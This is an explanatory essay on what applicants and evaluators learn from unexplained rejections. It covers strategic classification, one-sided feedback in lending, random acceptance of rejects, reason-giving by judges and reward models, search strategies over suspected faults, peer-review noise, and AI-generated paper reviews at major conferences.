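Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, similarly find that hiding the current rule can hurt evaluators who keep changing their rules. They assume that applicants respond to an average of past rules, much as students might look up a university's earlier cutoffs. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how much weight applicants give to older rules. In some cases, hiding the current rule multiplies the evaluator's worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.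 In others, it multiplies that number by the number of different applicants who could make themselves look the same. A typical evaluator might lose much less.

### Who loses when applicants have to guess

In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation, when applicants saw few decisions, the bank rejected roughly half of the creditworthy people it would have approved under a published rule.

The researchers also used Prosper's record of who knew whom, and let each person learn from their contacts' applications. One woman would have been approved if she had changed nothing. But nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she badly misjudged the rule, altered her application to fit what she thought it was, and was turned down. Another could have made the changes she needed, but she had few contacts and wrongly concluded that approval was out of reach. A well-connected applicant guessed correctly that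 she would pass and left her application alone.

What an applicant can learn also depends on who they know. In Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues' *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021), people learn a hidden scoring rule only from members of their own group, so they can find out only about features that vary within that group. If none of an applicant's friends has ever had a mortgage, the applicant can't learn from their results how much a mortgage counts.

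Bechavod and colleagues simulated this with credit data from Taiwan. The gap in improvement between two groups was about seven times as large when the researchers divided people by age as when they divided them by education. In theory, one group can end up worse than it started, although the evaluator is trying to help everyone improve. But this can happen only if the groups differ in which changes they find easy to make, not just in what they know.

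*The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models applicants who receive a noisy hint about the evaluator's rule and take it at face value. Richer applicants, who can change their features more easily, make bigger changes and so waste more effort on changes that don't help. With enough noise, they lose more than poorer applicants do. If applicants instead weigh the hint against their prior beliefs, the gap between the groups is often smallest when the evaluator reveals some information but not all of it.

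### How much openness costs

These results come from models in which people respond perfectly to whatever they believe. Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones, and a program used the data to predict things about them, much as some lenders do. The researchers offered some people up to 1,000 shillings if the program predicted that they had a high income. They gave only some participants details of the rule.

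Revealing an ordinary rule lowered its predictive performance by 23 percent on average, compared with about 8 percent for a rule designed to resist gaming. To design that rule, the researchers first paid people to change particular habits and measured how hard each was to change. Outgoing calls and messages were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and a simple average was easier to manipulate than a measure of how much call lengths varied.

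Secrecy still helped the evaluator a little in this experiment, contrary to what Ghalme and colleagues' result might suggest. But a bank would find it harder to keep its rule secret, because its applicants can learn from friends who have been refused over the years, and the participants had no such history to learn from. The 8 percent is probably close to the most that a well-designed rule would lose by being made public in a setting like this.

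An evaluator can also publish only part of a rule. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) give the example of a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who know both subjects are prepared either way, but those who know only one would have to learn the other to be safe.

In one of their simulations, a rule that ignored gaming made 62.9 percent of decisions correctly, and a published rule that allowed for gaming made 88.4 percent correctly. When the evaluator announced two possible rules and secretly used one, accuracy was 94.5 percent, and with three possible rules it was 99.2 percent. The researchers had constructed the data so that three rules would separate good applicants from bad ones almost perfectly. They also assumed that applicants always prepare for the worst, but an applicant willing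 to gamble would prepare for only one of the possible rules.

A reason for one rejection reveals far less than a published rule. It can help people cheat only if they can satisfy it without fixing the problem. A spammer who learns which word set off the filter will change the word, but an author who learns that the second experiment needs a control group has to run one, which improves the paper. The risk of gaming is therefore a good argument for withholding reasons that concern easily faked signs of quality, but a poor one for withholding reasons that concern quality itself.

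### Do explanations help people in general?

An evaluator who could safely give reasons might still doubt that they help. The best-known evidence is *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), a meta-analysis of 607 comparisons with 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, so a typical person who received it did better than about 66 percent of those who didn't. But in more than a third of the comparisons, feedback made performance worse.

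In a later summary, Kluger and DeNisi report that they found no evidence that telling people about failure has a different effect, on average, from telling them about success. Evaluators therefore can't easily defend silence on the ground that criticism discourages people.

Feedback tends to help students more when it explains the answer. *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij et al., 2015) combined 70 results from 40 studies of computer exercises. Telling students whether an answer was right had an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which is close to nothing. Giving them the correct answer had an effect of 0.32, and giving an explanation or something similar had an effect of 0.49. Explanations had a particularly large advantage for more demanding kinds of learning.

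This evidence draws on many studies, so it is stronger than the 1985 experiment in which students learned most from the correct answers alone. Individual results still ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, so a particular explanation can easily do harm. A student at a computer also gets an explanation prepared in advance for that exact question and can use it within seconds, whereas a rejected author gets comments that a busy reviewer wrote once and may need months to act on them.

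### What evaluators never find out

A rejected applicant may be the only person who knows that the evaluator made a mistake, but can hardly point it out without knowing the reason for the rejection. Evaluators who give no reasons lose this source of correction, and most have few others.

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and the FDA cannot observe how patients would have fared on a drug it refused. Funders have the same problem, which is called one-sided feedback. Learning theorists also call it "apple tasting", as *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) notes, because the only way to learn how an apple tastes is to bite it.

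An evaluator that sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts can become more confident in a wrong rule as it gains experience. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, recast here with invented lending details. Suppose 10 percent of a lender's applicants own their homes, 90 percent rent, and all would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ. It scores owners at +θ and renters at −θ, and the lender accepts anyone with a score of at least zero.

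If θ starts slightly above zero, the lender accepts only owners. All of them repay, so retraining on the results raises θ to its maximum and lowers the renters' score to its minimum, although no renter has ever had the chance to default. The lender ends up with a perfect repayment record but rejects nine good customers in ten. If it could see everyone's outcomes, retraining would set θ to zero and the lender would accept everybody.

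The example depends on a very crude model, in which evidence in favor of owners automatically counts against renters. A model with a separate number for each group wouldn't start to rate renters lower, but it wouldn't learn anything about them either.

Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a credit model on accepted loans makes it look more accurate than it is, because those loans seemed the least risky. Checks for discrimination have a similar gap, according to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026). A lender can compare how often accepted men and women repay, but the comparison leaves out any difference between the men and women it rejected.

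### Accepting some rejects at random

The direct remedy is to accept a few applicants whom the rule would reject. Suppose a lender turns down 10,000 people a year and lends to 200 of them anyway, chosen at random. If 180 repay, then probably between 86 and 94 percent of all the rejected applicants would repay. A lender that breaks even at 80 percent now knows that its rule is too strict. The choice has to be random, because if staff pick the 200 who look most promising, the lender learns little about the other 9,800.

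Some of these loans will go bad and cost the lender money. A lender can use an applicant to improve its estimates of risk or treat the applicant according to the estimates it already has, a dilemma that *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes as unavoidable. One early proposal was to accept everyone at first and learn from the results. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) argues that this leads to many bad acceptances at the start, and instead proposes taking a chance on a limited number of applicants in every round.

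Making a small share of decisions at random may reduce performance only slightly. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, compared a system that never chose at random with one that did so in 8 percent of decisions. Over nine months, random choices lowered the average score per decision by about half a percent. That score is only a stand-in for money collected, and the researchers did not evaluate the full effect on cash.

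Real data of this kind are rare. Kozodoi and colleagues had a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random, and could name only one earlier group with anything similar. They used it to test two cheaper remedies. Training the model on guesses about how rejected applicants would have behaved brought only modest gains. Allowing for the missing outcomes when judging how good the model was helped more. When the lender used this corrected estimate to decide how many people to accept, profit rose by about 8 percent.

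Valdrighi and colleagues suggest a more cautious method for lenders who can't experiment. The lender sets a range for how likely each rejected applicant was to repay, then trains the model to do well even if the true likelihood is at the worst end of that range. In simulated lending, this performed nearly as well as training on every applicant's outcome. But the range has to contain the true likelihood, and a lender that has never accepted a renter has little basis for setting a range for renters.

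A regulator could not approve rejected drugs at random, but it could have a second team re-examine some of them, as IJCAI did with 100 of its summarily rejected papers. Re-examination is safer than random approval but less informative, because the second team may share the first team's prejudices. Sometimes the evaluator can track what happens to the things it rejected. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes an automated trading system that keeps tracking the market for crypto tokens it decided not to buy. A journal could look up where its rejected papers appeared and how often other researchers cited them, though some would have changed in the meantime.

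### Does writing reasons improve the verdict?

In the MediaOne judgment, Chandrachud listed more careful decisions as one purpose of a reasoned order. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (John Zhuang Liu, 2018) provides some experimental support for this. Liu gave serving Chinese judges a case, and gave some of them information designed to make them dislike the defendant. Judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by this information than judges who went straight to the decision.

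Writing reasons probably helps more before a decision than after it. A judge who writes before deciding may notice that their dislike supports no legal argument, while one who has already decided may only produce a better excuse, like the judges who used legal techniques to justify biased results. Most form letters are written after the decision, so requiring reasons in them might not improve the decisions much.

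Writing reasons can also change a verdict without clearly improving it. In *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) studied cases in which the law and a sense of fairness conflict. According to a summary from Bar-Ilan University, judges who had to justify their decisions in writing tended to follow the formal law more closely and rely less on fairness. Following the law more closely makes decisions more predictable, which helps people trying to learn the rule, but it also hurts people whose best hope was mercy.

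Reward models can write reasons too. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes models that write a critique along with a score or a choice between two answers. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a critique can affect the score or choice only if the model writes it first.

Two of the experiments described earlier suggest that evaluators do better when they write an assessment before giving a judgment. Wang and colleagues' reward model worked better for training when it had learned to explain before marking phrases, by about seven percentage points on the programming test. Ye and Benton's graders that wrote an assessment first also stayed useful for longer than the one that gave only a score, though the score-only grader had learned from scores alone.

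As with judges, a reward model can reach the right verdict and give the wrong reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) measures this by comparing a model's critique with what people said about the same pair of answers. Another model turns the human comments into a checklist of h reasons, splits the critique into a claims, and counts the matches, M. The score is

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

If people gave five reasons and the critique makes eight claims, four of which match, the score is 8/13, or about 0.62. A critique that matched all five reasons but made 20 claims would score only 0.40, so a model can't do well just by listing every possible fault.

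## What can a learner do when no reasons will come?

An applicant who gets no reasons can still experiment by changing the work, resubmitting it and noting the verdict. How much the applicant learns depends on what each version contains.

### Eight suspected faults

Suppose a funder rejects a proposal without explanation, and the applicant lists eight possible faults. Exactly one is fatal, so the funder will accept any version that repairs it and reject all others.

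The applicant could repair faults 1 to 4 and leave the rest. If this version passes, the fatal fault is among the first four, and otherwise it is among the last four. The applicant then repairs two of the four remaining possibilities in the next version, and one of the last two in the version after that. Three submissions always find the fault, because each verdict halves the number of possible faults.

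Repairing one fault per version is slower. The first version has a seven-in-eight chance of rejection, so its verdict gives only 0.54 bits of information on average. The search takes 4.4 submissions on average and seven at most.

Now suppose that faults 2 and 7 are both fatal. The version that repairs faults 1 to 4 still contains fault 7, so the funder rejects it and the applicant wrongly concludes that the first four faults are harmless. Each later version repairs only some of the last four faults, so it still contains fault 2 and is also rejected. After three rejections, the applicant blames fault 8, which is harmless.

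Group testing, the mathematics of finding a few defective items by testing many at once, can avoid this problem. The applicant repairs everything except a group of suspected faults. A rejection then means the group contains a fatal fault, and an acceptance clears the whole group. The method in *Group Testing* (2019) finds k faults among n suspects in roughly k log₂ n tests, or about 20 for two faults among 1,000. With two faults among eight, it saves few or no tests compared with leaving one suspect unrepaired at a time.

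| What each version repairs | One fatal fault | Two, in different halves |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the remaining suspects | Found in 3 submissions | Only rejections |
| One suspect | Found in up to 7 | Only rejections |
| All but one | Found in up to 7 | Both found in 8 |
| All eight | Passes at once, cause unknown | Passes at once, cause unknown |

Most applicants should repair all eight if they can. They won't learn which repair mattered, so they may make seven unnecessary repairs to every future proposal. To find out, they would have to submit deliberately worse versions of a proposal that had already won funding. A programmer can submit worse versions to test software, which returns a verdict in seconds.

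### Slow verdicts and unlucky ones

If the funder decides twice a year, three submissions take a year and a half, and seven take three and a half years. Repairing everything is quicker, even if it takes several months. A search makes sense mainly when repairs take a lot of work and verdicts come quickly.

Chance is a bigger problem. Suppose the funder has money for only a quarter of the sound proposals. A version that repairs the fatal fault will still be rejected three times in four, so a rejection lowers the chance that the fault was in the repaired half only from 50 to 43 percent. An applicant who trusts each verdict and halves the list of possible faults three times will identify the right one 24 percent of the time, about twice as often as by guessing.

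There are halving methods for unreliable tests, such as those in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021), but every method needs extra tests, and here each test takes six months.

Real reviewing is very noisy too. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23 percent of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field*). One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists (Huang, 2026, *The Review Lottery*). The same version of a paper that one committee rejected therefore had about a 15 percent chance of being accepted by the other.

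Huang also estimates from public review scores that new reviewers would reverse 20 to 25 percent of decisions at ICLR, another large AI conference. The true share may be higher, since the method overestimated the consistency of decisions in one check against the NeurIPS experiment.

### Other people's verdicts

Anyone can study the papers that journals accept, but few venues make rejected papers public. ICLR does, so *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) could test how much a learner could get from papers and verdicts alone.

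Konan and colleagues trained models on about 25,000 anonymised ICLR papers, half of them accepted, without including any reviews. The best model, which used images of the pages, correctly predicted 68 percent of the verdicts on new papers, where guessing would get 50. They roughly estimate that even a perfect predictor would get only about 80 percent, because the decisions are so noisy. Their model did well on papers that reviewers had rated very high or very low, but little better than chance on those in the middle. It would therefore give the least guidance to researchers with borderline papers, who probably have the most use for it.

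A simple formula that counted things like words, references and mentions of figures reached 61 percent. Longer papers did better, and papers with long sentences did worse. Longer papers probably did better because they tend to contain more experiments, which reviewers like, so padding a paper with short sentences probably wouldn't help.

Konan and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model reasoned about each paper, predicted the verdict and earned a reward mainly for being right. Its accuracy was only 55 or 56 percent. With two possible verdicts, such a reward carries as much information as the verdict, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. A single noisy reward for a long chain of reasoning probably made it too hard to tell which steps had helped.

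Applicants can also pool their outcomes. Suppose three applicants' proposals share the same eight suspected faults, one of them fatal. The first applicant repairs faults 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second repairs 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third repairs 1, 3, 5 and 7. If only the second proposal passes, the fatal fault is number 6, because it is the only one that the second applicant repaired and the other two did not. Together they have found it in one round instead of three. Few proposals have exactly the same faults, however. Those from companies applying under the same regulation may be more alike, but the companies are often rivals and have little reason to share their results.

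Learners who pool their rejections also need successes to compare them with. The fellowship applicants who searched their proposals for forbidden words looked only at rejected proposals, and the same words may have been just as common in the successful ones. The evidence from Reddit bystanders who saw explanations for the removal of other people's posts suggests that watching others is not enough either.

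ICLR authors have a larger pool of past decisions to learn from. The website *ICLR 2026 Acceptance Prediction* forecasts decisions with a method that got 87.5 percent of the previous year's right. But it works from reviewers' scores, so it can't help anyone who has only a verdict. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) compared scores with written comments across more than 30,000 ICLR submissions. Scores predicted 91 percent of decisions and comments only 81 percent, partly because reviewers are polite, so when a low score comes with a kind review, the score is the better guide to the decision.

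### Insiders, appeals and other evaluators

Someone who has sat on a panel can say what panels usually dislike, but they can only guess why a particular application was rejected unless they were on the panel that decided it. Not everyone knows such a person. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes elite networks where critique is constant, while early-career researchers outside rich or English-speaking institutions struggle to get any. In Ghalme and colleagues' loan simulation, applicants with few or unlucky contacts could badly misjudge the lending rule.

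An appeal can force a decision-maker to give reasons. MediaOne got them after 15 months and two defeats in court, and the couple in the visa case got them after nearly three years. The fellowship applicants who appealed got another uninformative reply, and IJCAI allowed no appeals. Appealing suits people who have a legal right to be heard, money for a lawyer and a project that can wait.

An author can easily switch to an evaluator who gives reasons by choosing a journal that sends most papers to reviewers, but a broadcaster can't switch because only one ministry grants licences. A less selective venue also offers a better chance of success, which is similar to how developers start a model on easier tasks. But the new evaluator can explain only its own decision, so a second journal's critique may have little to do with why the first one rejected the paper.

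### Getting the critique from an AI reviewer

An author can also ask a language model for the critique that the venue didn't send. The largest trial of such reviews so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference's system reviewed all 22,977 papers in full review in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and then criticised and revised its own draft. The AI reviews didn't include scores or replace any human reviewers.

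In 5,834 responses to the organisers' survey, people rated human and AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points that people hadn't considered. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors. 54 percent found the AI reviews useful and 20 percent did not. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have replied more often.

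Biswas and colleagues then planted 783 flaws in published papers. The system found 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for a model given a single prompt. It caught 76 percent of the flaws in correctness but only 45 percent of those in significance. In the survey's written comments, respondents also complained most often that AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly.

Authors at ICML 2026 could get an AI critique before they submitted. Google's Paper Assistant Tool divides a paper into segments, has separate agents check each one, and combines their reports. Any author whose account on the submission site was more than a month old could use it. It critiqued about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour each. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, the conference's own account, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report that 35 percent of respondents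 with theoretical papers learned of gaps that took more than an hour to fix, and 31 percent of those with experimental results ran new experiments.

The tool also raised false alarms, including claims that correct proofs were wrong. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 65 percent of ICML respondents found the tool's feedback mostly or entirely factual. The share of authors who found it very or mostly helpful is 73 percent in the first account of the survey and 91 percent in the second. Both figures could be too high, since satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer. *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* (Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues) announces a similar but limited offer for NeurIPS 2026, and *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to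 ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues) announces another such offer for ICLR 2027.

Neither the AAAI nor the ICML trial gave critiques to a random half of the authors, so neither shows whether an AI critique gets more papers accepted. Wang and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 31,020 preprints in 2024. Authors who were emailed an AI critique posted one extra revision for every 200 papers in the next month. Few authors revise in any given month, so this was a 13 percent rise. The effect was clear only among less established authors and those outside English-speaking countries. The study didn't measure whether the papers got better. Many authors may never have opened the email, and models have improved a lot since.

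### Can an AI reviewer predict the decision?

Researchers measure this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.71 on 504 papers from ICLR 2026, according to *Style over Substance?* (2026).

Some reviewers at that conference had a language model write their reviews, and 8,015 papers received both human and AI reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that, for these papers, the average human score predicted the decisions with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the average AI score. The gap may exaggerate the human advantage, since most papers probably had more human scores to average. But the people making the decisions had read the AI reviews, so 0.71 may overstate how well AI scores predict decisions.

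Newer models don't settle whether a paper should be accepted. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 current models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, gave 62 percent a score on the accepting side. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 10 percent, and no paper moved up. When an author asks a model "accept or reject?", the answer may therefore depend more on the model's version than on the paper.

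The models' rankings were steadier, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two versions' rankings of 57 papers. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's ranking agreed with two human reviewers better than a third human's did (0.44 against 0.23), though the gap could just about be due to chance. Guo will compare the rankings with the real decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

The critiques also list too many faults to explain why a paper failed. Opus 5.5's critiques contained a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and another model that checked them against the text judged 83 percent to be supported. Most of the complaints are probably fair, but the author still doesn't know which one led to the rejection, as in the earlier example with eight faults.

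Models also weigh faults differently from people and from each other. Four models identified the same discrepancy in a prize-winning paper and gave it 4, 4, 3 and 2 out of 4. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) found that models criticized missing comparisons with other methods more often than people did, while people more often criticized computing costs. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) found that GPT-5 was no better than the older GPT-4o at judging whether finance and accounting papers mattered. An AI critique is therefore a better guide to what is wrong with a paper than to why a particular venue rejected it.

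### Learning to please the wrong evaluator

With most of these tactics, the learner builds a picture of the evaluator from incomplete evidence. Each tactic has a rough counterpart in machine learning.

| Human tactic | Machine counterpart |
|---|---|
| Repairing suspected faults in groups | Halving a list of code changes to find the one that broke a test |
| Studying accepted work | Training on demonstrations |
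| Pooling outcomes | Comparing a group of attempts at the same task |
| Asking an insider | Getting a hint from a stronger model |
| Appealing | Checking whether the test itself is wrong |
| Moving to an evaluator who explains | Training where failures produce error messages |
| Using an AI reviewer | Training against a reward model |

People who use the approach in the last row risk over-optimisation too. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model papers and their AI reviews, and had it rewrite the papers without adding any new science. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, and the papers became more alike. Asking several AI reviewers is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because their scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

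The real reviewers may be using AI as well. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5 percent of surveyed ICML 2026 reviewers whom the conference had forbidden to use AI said they used it anyway. A paper revised to suit an AI reviewer might therefore do better with some human reviewers without being a better paper.

An author can also prepare for a hostile reviewer and never get one. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a personal blog post, recommends a tool that simulates a hostile reviewer, so that authors can frame their papers to withstand a real one. This could prevent a careless rejection, but an author who always expects hostility may write papers that are worse for other readers.

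Direct evidence that people draw false lessons from rejections is scarce, partly because nobody can show that a lesson is false without knowing the real reason. The NeurIPS experiment suggests how easily people could draw them. Suppose 1,000 rejected authors each make a change that has no effect, such as a new title, and resubmit at similar odds. About 150 will be accepted, and each will seem to have good evidence that the change helped. Other authors will make a real improvement, be rejected again and undo it.

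A learner can test their idea of what reviewers want by predicting verdicts they haven't seen. An ICLR author could take 50 old submissions, half of them accepted, and guess which ones got in. Someone guessing at random would get 34 or more right less than 1 percent of the time, and 34 is about what Konan and colleagues' best model would score. An author who scores 26 has done about as well as chance, and should probably stop rewriting papers to suit that idea.
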